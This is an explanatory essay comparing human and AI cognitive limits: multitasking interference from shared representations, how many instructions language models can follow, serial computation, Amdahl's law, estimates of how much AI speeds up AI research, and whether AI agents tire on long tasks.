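| Name the colour | Colour | Speech |
| Point to the word | Word | Hand |
| Both together | Colour and word | Speech and hand |
| Read the word aloud | Word | Speech |

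Turning on both tasks also turns on everything the network needs to read the word aloud. Because the network has learned that task too, "green" competes with "red" as the spoken response. If it has also learned to point to the colour that matches the ink, the ink will bias its pointing towards red in the same way.

A second representation of words, connected only to the hand, would avoid the collision, but the network would then have to learn to recognise words twice. With a shared representation, everything it learned about recognising words for reading also helps with pointing, but it must name the colour first and then point. This kind of sharing also causes the binding problem.

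### Counting the tasks that can run together

In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), an early version of the *Topological limits* paper, Petri, Musslick and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for counting how many tasks can run together. They draw each task as a dot and join two dots with a line if the tasks conflict. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. The answer is the size of the largest set of dots with no lines between them.

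The three Stroop tasks are reading the word aloud, naming the colour and pointing to the word. They all conflict with one another, so a person can do only one at a time. For someone who had never learned to read aloud, the other two tasks would not conflict, and that person could do both at once. Tapping a foot to a drumbeat doesn't conflict with any of these tasks, so either person could do it at the same time.

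Petri and colleagues tested the method on 480 small networks, each trained on between 4 and 30 tasks. They inferred which tasks conflicted from how similar the network's internal activity was for different tasks. The size of the largest conflict-free set almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks that the network could do together with at least 90 percent accuracy. The researchers had fixed some connections so that tasks with the same input had to share a representation. The result is therefore strong evidence that sharing representations limits multitasking, but it does not show that networks would share them without this constraint.

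How many tasks can run together depends heavily on overlap. A network with 12 inputs and 12 outputs could learn any of the following sets of tasks:

| Connections the network has learned | Tasks learned | Most tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each input to its own output | 12 | 12 |
| Six separate groups, each with every connection between two inputs and two outputs | 24 | 6 |
| Three separate groups, each with every connection between four inputs and four outputs | 48 | 3 |
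| Every input to every output | 144 | 1 |

The most flexible network can do 144 tasks, but only one at a time. Doubling the inputs and outputs while keeping the groups the same size would double the number of tasks that can be done at once in the first three rows, but the last row would stay at one. Petri and colleagues similarly found that this maximum grows in proportion to the size of the network if the average overlap between tasks stays the same. For a given average overlap, the maximum is higher when the overlap is concentrated in some tasks than when it is spread evenly.

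This maximum assumes that someone has picked tasks that don't conflict, but people can't usually choose which demands arrive together. If any two tasks have a probability *p* of conflicting, independently of the rest, the chance that *m* tasks can all run together is

$$(1-p)^{m(m-1)/2}$$

because *m* tasks form *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. With *p* = 0.1, two tasks are compatible 90 percent of the time, five are all compatible 35 percent of the time, and ten less than 1 percent of the time. Petri and colleagues found that the number of tasks a network can be expected to run from an arbitrary set grows much more slowly than the network does. Part of this follows from the measure, since a person who wants to do five things can do at most five, however large their brain is. Still, a large brain clearly does not escape the problem by size alone.

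Conflicts through a third task could also explain the psychological refractory period. Answering a tone aloud and answering a light by hand seem to be separate tasks, but they could still conflict because people can also answer tones by hand and name lights aloud. If this overlap causes the delay, two signals in the same sense might be expected to interfere more than a sound and a light, but Pashler found no clear sign of this in his review. The comparison is difficult because changing the sense usually also changes how naturally the signal goes with the response. A better test would measure the overlap directly. Petri and colleagues suggest building the conflict graph from brain scans of people doing one task at a time, then using it to predict which tasks they can combine.

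### Learning quickly or multitasking well

A brain might avoid the trouble that shared representations cause by keeping its tasks separate. Sagiv and colleagues worked out when an ideal learner would do this. Their learner faces 1,000 rounds of up to four tasks and earns a point for each correct answer. It can do all the tasks in a round at once if it uses separate representations. Shared representations let it learn faster, but it then has to do the tasks one at a time, losing *C* points on the second task, 2*C* on the third and 3*C* on the fourth.

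In one case, separate representations took twice as long to learn, and the learner valued later points slightly less than earlier ones. *C* had to reach about 0.75 before separate representations were worth learning. At that value, two tasks done in turn earn only 1.25 points, compared with 2 if done together. Shared representations still earn as much overall because the learner starts getting answers right much sooner and 70 percent of rounds contain only one task. But Sagiv and colleagues assumed the difference in learning speed, so their model shows the consequences of the trade-off without establishing that it exists.

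In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020), Ravi, Musslick and colleagues tested the trade-off in a deep network that controlled a simulated drone over an ocean containing whales, dolphins and boats. The network received a GPS position and a camera image, and could report either where something was or what it was. These two inputs and two outputs gave four tasks, at most two of which could run together.

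Researchers varied the share of a network's internal units that its tasks had in common, from none to all. With more overlap, the network learned faster but made more errors when it did two tasks at once. This is good evidence for a design trade-off, because the researchers changed the overlap directly and both effects increased with it. Some interference remained even with no imposed overlap, so sharing those units was not its only source.

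Ravi and colleagues also started other networks with heavily shared representations and made them practise two tasks at once for up to 90 percent of their training. More of this practice made the representations more separate, especially in the later layers, and improved multitasking, but it slowed learning. The researchers then built a program that chose between practising tasks together and practising them one at a time, without knowing in advance how much reward it would lose by doing tasks in turn. The program earned close to the better strategy's reward when one strategy was clearly superior, but did less well when the two were nearly equal.

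Practice may separate task representations in people too. A learner driver may have to stop talking at a junction, while an experienced driver can usually carry on. Sagiv and colleagues cite brain research by Garner and Dux (2015) as evidence that representations of two tasks become more separate as people practise the tasks together. If so, people start with shared representations because these are quick to learn, then build separate ones for tasks they often do together. Some interference can remain even after long practice, though.

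### Language models with many instructions

Language models also face several demands at once when a prompt contains many instructions. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how many very simple rules GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could follow. Each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Kutomanov also describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68 percent of the 500.

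When the rules are more varied, models fail with far fewer of them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with up to 12 rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Newer models may do better, and some of the low scores probably have a cause other than overload. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, followed 22.4 percent of the rules overall, and 22.4 percent of its answers followed every rule. It must have followed either all the rules or none in almost every answer, which looks more like a failure to produce a usable answer than like overload.

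Much of the decline would occur even if the rules did not interfere with each other. A model that follows each rule 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, will follow all of eight rules only 43 percent of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. Rules that tended to fail together usually depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences, so one wrong count broke both.

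But accumulation can't be the whole explanation, because the average success rate for individual rules also fell, from 72 percent with one rule to 41 percent with eight. Each new rule made the others slightly harder to follow, and the drop could not be traced to particular pairs of rules. Success fell most for rules that the model had to keep track of throughout its answer, such as limits on word length, while including a required word remained easy. Asking models to plan first did not help, and having them check their work or make five attempts raised the limit by only one or two rules.

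*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the failures to interference between instructions. In its main example, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and in doing so broke four of the seven other instructions. The two findings may be compatible, because Vasileva excluded rules that could not all be satisfied together, while real prompts often contain conflicting instructions.

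The closest equivalent of the human experiments is in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026), which tested whether three language models still followed a formatting rule for a piece of writing when the prompt also contained other work. The models followed the rule 86 to 89 percent of the time without the extra work, and 67 to 72 percent of the time with five arithmetic problems added. Compliance seemed to fall most for rules about the end of the answer, such as closing with a set phrase, although there were only six examples of each kind of rule.

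Adding a rule also made OpenAI's o4-mini less accurate at arithmetic, but by less than Mittal's headline figure suggests. With a single problem, the rule lowered accuracy from 93 to 86 percent. The headline drop, from 93 to 27 percent, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one. Accuracy was higher with five problems than with three, which we would not expect if the model were overloaded.

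Mittal reports that emphasising the rule and adding a reminder raised compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. However, the prompts with reminders also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. In a further experiment that used several rules at once and varied only the reminder, the reminder raised compliance by just 2 to 6 points on average.

Models given several tasks at once can also fail because they divide their effort badly. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models several problems in one prompt and told them to answer one by one. DeepSeek-R1 did as well on easy arithmetic as it did with one problem at a time, but its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition fell from 82 to 52 percent. It often skipped problems, and weaker models spent too long on the first one. Putting the easy problems first improved the results. These models are now old. Their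 failures look more like poor scheduling than like tasks interfering with each other inside a network.

None of these tests measured whether the tasks shared internal representations. They show that models become less reliable as demands accumulate, but they are weak evidence that the cause is the same as in people.

### Running the tasks in separate copies

An engineer can solve several problems at once without putting them all in one prompt. Ravi and colleagues point out that copies of one trained network can each run a different task. The copies keep the benefits of shared representations, and their tasks don't collide because each copy has its own activity. Ravi and colleagues consider this inefficient because memory and computation grow with the number of tasks.

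In practice, a computer can process ten texts with much less memory than ten full copies of a model would need. It stores the weights separately from the activity that passes through them, and can apply the same weights to all ten texts, in turn or side by side, without mixing the texts up. Each text needs only its own record of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so ten copies would take up 2,000. At 240 kilobytes per token, as in the earlier example, the records for ten texts of 10,000 tokens each take up 24 gigabytes, so one copy of the model and all ten records take up 224. The computer still has to do about ten times as much arithmetic as for one text.

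A brain's connections both store what it has learned and carry its current activity, so two tasks that use the same neurons at the same moment mix their signals. To keep the signals apart, the brain would need another set of neurons with the same connections. It can't copy connections and can only train new ones, which is probably part of what happens when people practise two tasks together. Interference between tasks is therefore a design trade-off that any network with shared representations faces, but the lack of an easy way around it comes from the brain's biology.

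Copies also need to coordinate if their tasks affect each other. Ten copies form 45 pairs that might have to exchange information. Sending all messages through one coordinator reduces the 45 links to ten, but the coordinator then has to handle many demands at once. Copies can also overwrite each other's work, as the agents did with their shared wiki table in Anthropic's legal task.

Some work is hard to divide among copies of a model. Extra copies help little with a problem whose steps depend on one another. Vasileva's rules all apply to the same piece of writing, so a copy that fixes the sentence count may break the word limit. Copies can also compete for an output. Two copies can plan different routes at the same time, but a car can follow only one.

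## Slow thought and the claim that AI thinks faster

People are slow even with a single task and no distractions. A volunteer in a laboratory needs a few hundred milliseconds to press the right key after a signal, and a sentence that comes to mind in a moment can take twenty seconds to type. A computer chip completes billions of cycles per second, so many people conclude that AI must think far faster than humans.

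### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one possibility from 1,024. Their first example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, with about five characters to a word:

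$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}}\times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

English carries only about one bit per character because it is predictable, whereas a free choice among 26 letters takes 4.7 bits. Anyone who reads "once upon a ti" can guess the next two letters, so those letters carry almost no information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

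Blindfolded speedcubing shows that slow fingers do not explain the figure. A competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second that does not depend on how fast the hands move. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities.

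| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Professional play in the video game StarCraft | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising an object | 30 to 50 |

The highest figures are ten times the lowest, so 10 bits per second is a rough average. All of them are far below the rate at which the senses take in information. One colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million in each eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, which is a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. Meister told The Transmitter that they call this ratio "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

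The ratio depends partly on where one measures. The eye compresses its signals before sending them to the brain, and the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, so measuring there makes the ratio ten times smaller. The figures for the eye and optic nerve are also capacities, while the figures for behaviour describe information that people actually used.

### What the measure leaves out

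Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, argues that the data needed to complete a task isn't the only thing that matters, because rich sensory experience may feed into the simpler picture that people act on. But Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, which are what people usually have in mind when they compare their thinking with a machine's.

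Many people also feel they see far more than 10 bits of detail per second. Zheng and Meister reply that this is largely an illusion. People see sharply only within a few degrees of the point where they are looking, and they fill in the rest because they can look there whenever they like. Zheng and Meister also consider an artist who paints whole cities after a helicopter ride. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

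If anything, the figure is too high for most people. The average typist manages 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) measured a similar rate, 3 to 4 bits per second, in a laboratory test of how quickly people can select the information they need (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*).

A more serious problem is that the measure counts the choices people make, not the work behind them. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits in 600 seconds, less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A typist's rate is about a thousand times higher, but that doesn't mean the typist is thinking a thousand times faster. A computer that runs for a week to test whether a huge number is prime also produces only one bit. The estimate of 10 bits per second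 is therefore good evidence of how fast people can take in and act on information, but weak evidence of how much computation they do in between.

### Why people are slow

Zheng and Meister calculate that a typical neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits per second by itself, as much as the whole person. This is evidence against explaining the gap by noisy neurons, which the brain might need millions of to produce one dependable signal. Zheng and Meister think the gap comes largely from the brain handling one train of thought at a time, while the senses process millions of signals in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

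Zheng and Meister suggest that thinking about one thing at a time goes back to the first nervous systems, which steered animals towards food. An animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so early animals did not need several plans at once. They also suggest that human ancestors lived where 10 bits per second was fast enough. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither identifies the circuits that impose the limit.

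Brain tissue does limit the speed of each step. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 percent faster. If that relationship held throughout, signals ten times as fast would need axons a hundred times as wide, using a hundred times the energy. Wider axons would also push neurons further apart, so signals would have further to travel. Packing neurons closer together would require thinner axons, but axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres start firing by accident. The slowness of individual steps is a substrate artifact, because the speed of electronic signals doesn't depend on width in this way.

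### Ten million times faster, or a hundred

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used hardware speeds to argue that AI could think faster than humans. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Axons carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while light in an optical link travels at 300 million metres per second. Bostrom imagined that a digital copy of a human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

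Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a much smaller claim in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but warns that the physical world, or the software it uses, may slow it down. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a roughly tenfold speed-up.

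Suppose a person speaks at 160 words a minute. If thinking speed rose in proportion to clock speed, a machine ten million times faster would produce about 27 million words a second. No language model comes near that rate, because a processor cycle and a neuron firing do different amounts of work.

The brain makes up for its slow parts by having so many of them. Zheng and Meister put the number of synapses at about 10¹⁴. If each receives three signals a second, the brain handles 3 × 10¹⁴ in total. An AI chip that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second does only about three times as many. One calculation may not be equivalent to one signal at a synapse, but by this count the chip's advantage is far smaller than the factor of ten million.

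The number of steps a system can take in sequence each second is a better guide to speed. Suppose a model has 60 layers and writes 100 tokens a second. Each token has to pass through the layers in order, so the model runs 6,000 layers in sequence each second. That is about 30 times the rate of a neuron that can fire 200 times a second.

### How fast a model writes

Commercial language models have generally written between tens and a few hundred tokens a second, depending on the model and the hardware. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, since four tokens make about three words. That is 28 times the pace of a lecture, 38 times that of an expert typist and 88 times that of an average typist. The model's rate is about 375 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's measure. Amodei's range therefore looks about right for writing.

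The advantage is larger for reading, because a transformer can process all the words of a prompt in parallel. It can be much smaller for difficult questions. At this speed, a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-word answer takes about 204 seconds, or an average of 88 words of the answer per minute. An expert typist who already knew what to write would finish sooner. A person who had to work out the answer might need hours, but the model's advantage would then depend on how much reasoning each needed as well as on speed.

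Moving data often limits a model's speed. To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example has 200 gigabytes of weights, which take 25 milliseconds to fetch from memory that delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic for that token, about 200 billion calculations, would take the chip described above only 0.2 milliseconds. The chip is therefore idle nearly all of the time, and the model writes at most 40 tokens a second.

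Engineers can shorten the wait by dividing the weights among several chips, or by designing models that use only some of their weights for each token. Dividing the weights adds another delay, because the chips have to exchange results at every layer. Light travels 15 centimetres during one cycle of a processor running at two billion cycles per second, so a message takes at least 2,000 cycles to cross a 300-metre building. Signals also take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. These delays grow with the size of any system, whatever it is made of, but a machine's signals travel so much faster that it can be far bigger than a brain before the delays match.

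### Problems whose steps depend on one another

Adding processors speeds up a computation only when they can work on separate parts of it at the same time. To add up a million numbers, half a million processors can each add one pair, then half of them can add pairs of the results, and so on. They finish in 20 rounds, whereas a single processor would need almost a million additions. Some other problems don't seem to allow this kind of speedup.

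*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain the difference. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square may depend on the one before, so the extra people would have to wait. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people speed up only the easy ones.

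Their formal definition uses a network's depth, which is the number of steps it takes in sequence, and its width, which is how much it does at each step. A problem of size *N* is parallel if a network can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of log *N* and a width that grows no faster than some power of *N*. Otherwise it is inherently serial. The logarithm grows slowly, so adding a million numbers takes only 20 rounds of addition, compared with 10 for a thousand.

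Computing the pattern known as Rule 110 is a simple example of a problem that appears to be serial. The pattern starts with a row of black and white cells, and the colour of each cell in the next row depends on three cells above it. Processors can share the work of filling in one row, but nobody knows a general way to reach row 1,000 without working through the rows before it. Liu and colleagues propose that other problems are also inherently serial, including predicting the motion of many colliding objects, making decisions in sequence and answering mathematical questions.

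The theory assumes that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions cannot be made parallel in this sense. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The theory also concerns the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the examples that come up in practice, or give a close enough answer. A weather forecaster, for instance, does not need the exact position of every molecule of air.

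Transformers run into this limit because they have a fixed number of layers. A model with 60 layers can do only 60 layers of computation in sequence before it produces a token, however wide the layers are. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more, because it can use each token to compute the next. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. This is a theoretical reason why models that reason at length are slow, and why developers cannot simply replace the long reasoning with a wider network.

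Experiments support this explanation. Liu and colleagues cite Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), who found that one long chain of reasoning did better on mathematics than a vote among several short ones with the same total number of tokens. In another experiment, a network with eight layers controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with four layers, each 16 times as wide. Voting is only one way to use parallel computation, so these results do not prove that the problems are inherently serial.

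Diffusion models can draft a whole passage at once and then refine it over many rounds, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the wait. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the rounds add only a constant amount of serial computation, even if there are infinitely many.

If the assumption about serial problems is right, the need for many steps comes from computation and applies to people and machines alike, but the time each step takes depends on the hardware. A machine whose steps are 30 times faster than a person's would solve the same serial problem in one-thirtieth of the time using the same method. Adding a thousand more machines would not make it any faster.

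### Amdahl's law

Most jobs also contain steps that have nothing to do with thinking speed. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, an engineer for a factory to deliver a part, and a lawyer for a client to reply. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out how much such steps matter. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

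$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose a project takes 40 hours, of which 32 are spent reading, writing and programming, and eight waiting for a test to run. If an AI does that work 50 times faster, the 32 hours shrink to about 38 minutes, but the test still takes eight hours. The formula gives 1/(0.2 + 0.8/50) = 1/0.216, so the whole project runs about 4.6 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI could make it only five times faster.

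| Share of the job that speeds up | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

When only half of a job speeds up, making that half 50 times faster instead of 10 times faster barely changes the total time. At 50 times faster, increasing the share of the job that speeds up from 80 to 95 percent triples the overall speedup. A company that wants faster results may therefore gain more from removing a wait than from buying a faster model.

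The law applies to a single job with fixed steps, but people can change the steps. A good simulation might replace some laboratory tests, and a manager might stop requiring approval for small decisions. An AI can also start other projects while it waits, or run copies of itself to work on several at once. It then finishes more work in a week, but none of the projects gets done sooner.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

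AI companies use their own models to develop new ones, so their progress is a practical test of the speed claim. Because much of this research takes place on computers, physical delays should slow it less than they slow biology research. Researchers still have to wait for training runs and computing power.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

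The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

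Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), a data consultant, cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so more complicated work may not have sped up as much.

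METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If four-fifths of the extra 0.9 came from AI, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI made research roughly 1.6 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that could happen if AI did 38 percent of the work 50 times faster, or 56 percent of it three times faster. Both cases give the same overall pace, so we could not work out how fast the models think even from an exact figure for the acceleration.

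Measures of individual work can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. A July analysis by METR (2026) estimates from this that each researcher had become more than twice as productive. If coding was originally half the job, a standard economic model gives a productivity gain of the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code nobody would have bothered to write before, and writing code 20 times faster gains nothing if the code is only 5 percent as valuable.

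The analyst also distinguishes a researcher's productivity from the pace of research, which also depends on computing power that does not increase when researchers work faster. The analyst guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. Researchers' own reports are not a reliable check. In an early-2025 study cited in METR's May survey of AI use (2026), people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points.

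Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026. The company's internal index of model ability had risen steadily. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score for one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

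The 88 percent figure does not show how much time people spent on those changes. If the other 12 percent took no time and nothing else became faster, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.14 times. But a person's contribution to a change could be a one-line instruction or a day of work, and AI could have done the rest quickly. The company was also assessing itself with its own index. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That claim is hard to reconcile with the October report.

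The two companies may really differ, or their indexes may measure different things. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. If people's share of the work keeps shrinking, research could speed up a good deal even if the models write no faster.

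## Fatigue and the claim that AI does not tire

A worker's output depends on stamina as well as speed. People get worse at many tasks the longer they continue, even when each moment is easy. During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch a screen before starting to miss submarines. To find out, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second, and occasionally made a double jump that the watcher had to report. In results published in 1948, volunteers missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

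Mackworth's volunteers did not get worse when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and a telephone message asking them to do better restored their performance for a while. Later researchers found that watchers decline partly because they grow more cautious. When signals turn out to be rare, watchers want more evidence before they report one, so they give fewer false alarms but also miss more signals. But when events come quickly and watchers have to compare each one with a standard held in memory, they also get worse at telling signals from other events.

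### Two accounts of mental fatigue

One account of mental fatigue is metabolic. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had volunteers spend more than six hours on either hard or easy versions of the same mental exercises. By the end of the day, those who did the hard versions showed signs of more glutamate, a chemical neurons use to signal to each other, in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps control attention. They had also become more inclined to choose rewards that came soon and took little effort. The researchers proposed that hard thinking makes glutamate build up, and that the brain then avoids effort to limit the build-up. So far the evidence is correlational, and *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, a review of the physiology, describes the link only as an association.

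In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed instead that fatigue signals that effort would be better spent elsewhere. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their description of the feeling of effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of carrying on, especially the opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. Daydreaming, for example, is always available and immediately rewarding. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, says Kurzban's model predicts that people who can expect only a fixed reward will put in less and less effort over time.

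Mackworth's telephone message fits this account better, since a few words can change how much a task seems to matter but can hardly clear a chemical from the brain. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the lateral prefrontal cortex before people chose whether to do more mental work. In their model of those choices, the disruption reduced fatigue from accumulated effort. The region therefore seems to help produce fatigue, but it could do so by tracking opportunity costs or by responding to its own chemistry. The two accounts are compatible, since a build-up of glutamate could be one of the costs that fatigue reflects. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines energy, opportunity costs and structural bottlenecks, and adds a gradual weakening of the brain circuits that do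 the effortful work.

A build-up of glutamate would be a biological limit, because computer chips have no glutamate. Opportunity cost, however, would still apply to a machine. A company with a limited number of chips has to decide when an agent should abandon a bug it has spent six hours trying to fix, since the chips could be used for other work. The company can calculate whether to stop the agent or let it continue at full strength. Any system with limited resources has to make such decisions, but it can make them without the lapses of attention that people have as they tire.

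### What "never tires" could mean

Kaj Sotala, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2012 that a digital mind that did not get bored or tired of its work would have a clear advantage over people. He was discussing possible future minds, but people now often say the same about existing AI, especially agents that can work around the clock. The claim that AI does not tire could mean that it needs no rest, that it makes no more errors late in a long job than early on, or that it keeps everything it has learned from one job to the next.

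Deployed language models do not need rest in the ordinary sense. A model answers its ten-thousandth request of the day with the same weights as its first, and the arithmetic does not depend on how long the server has been running. A machine that kept learning might need time to consolidate what it learned, but another copy could take over its work in the meantime.

The hazard rate shows whether errors increase over a long job, something a long list of failed jobs does not show. It is the chance of a first fatal error in the next unit of work, given that none has happened yet. Mackworth's watchers were more likely to miss a signal in their second half hour than in their first, and an agent that tired in this way would have a rising hazard rate.

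### Failing without tiring

The simplest alternative is a constant hazard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to tests by METR, which had measured AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and timed how long people took to do them. If *T* is the length of task at which half of an agent's attempts succeed, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

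$$S(t)=0.5^{\,t/T}$$

Both lengths are in human working time, so a one-hour task is one that takes a person an hour, however quickly the agent works. Ord compares *T* to the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a *T* of one hour completes 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 0.4 percent of eight-hour tasks. To find the longest task it can complete 80 percent of the time, we solve 0.5^(*t*/*T*) = 0.8, which gives

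$$t=T\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32\,T$$

or about 19 minutes. For 90 percent success the limit is 9 minutes, and for 99 percent it is 52 seconds.

An AI agent that has a 50 percent chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal error does not get tired. If it reaches the eighth hour, its chance of getting through that hour is the same as it was in the first. It fails more often on long tasks because they give it more chances to make a fatal error. Similarly, an agent that completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time has a slightly more than 50 percent chance of failing by the 69th step, even though it is as reliable on that step as on the first.

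METR's data roughly fitted the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those task lengths is 0.25, compared with the predicted 0.32. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 percent of the 12-hour tasks.

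### Does the hazard fall, or do the tasks differ?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on another analyst's more flexible model of the same kind of data, known as a Weibull curve, in which

$$S(t)=0.5^{\,(t/T)^k}$$

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. With *T* fixed at one hour, the values of *k* give very different results:

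| Value of *k* | Longest task with 80% success (minutes) | Success on two-hour tasks (%) | Success on four-hour tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (estimate for people) | 3 | 41 | 31 |
| 0.6 (typical estimate for AI) | 9 | 35 | 20 |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 19 | 25 | 6 |
| 1.5 (an example of tiring) | 28 | 14 | 0.4 |

Taken literally, these estimates mean that agents become more reliable as they work, and people even more so. But people do tire, so the estimate for people should make us doubt that the method can detect fatigue at all.

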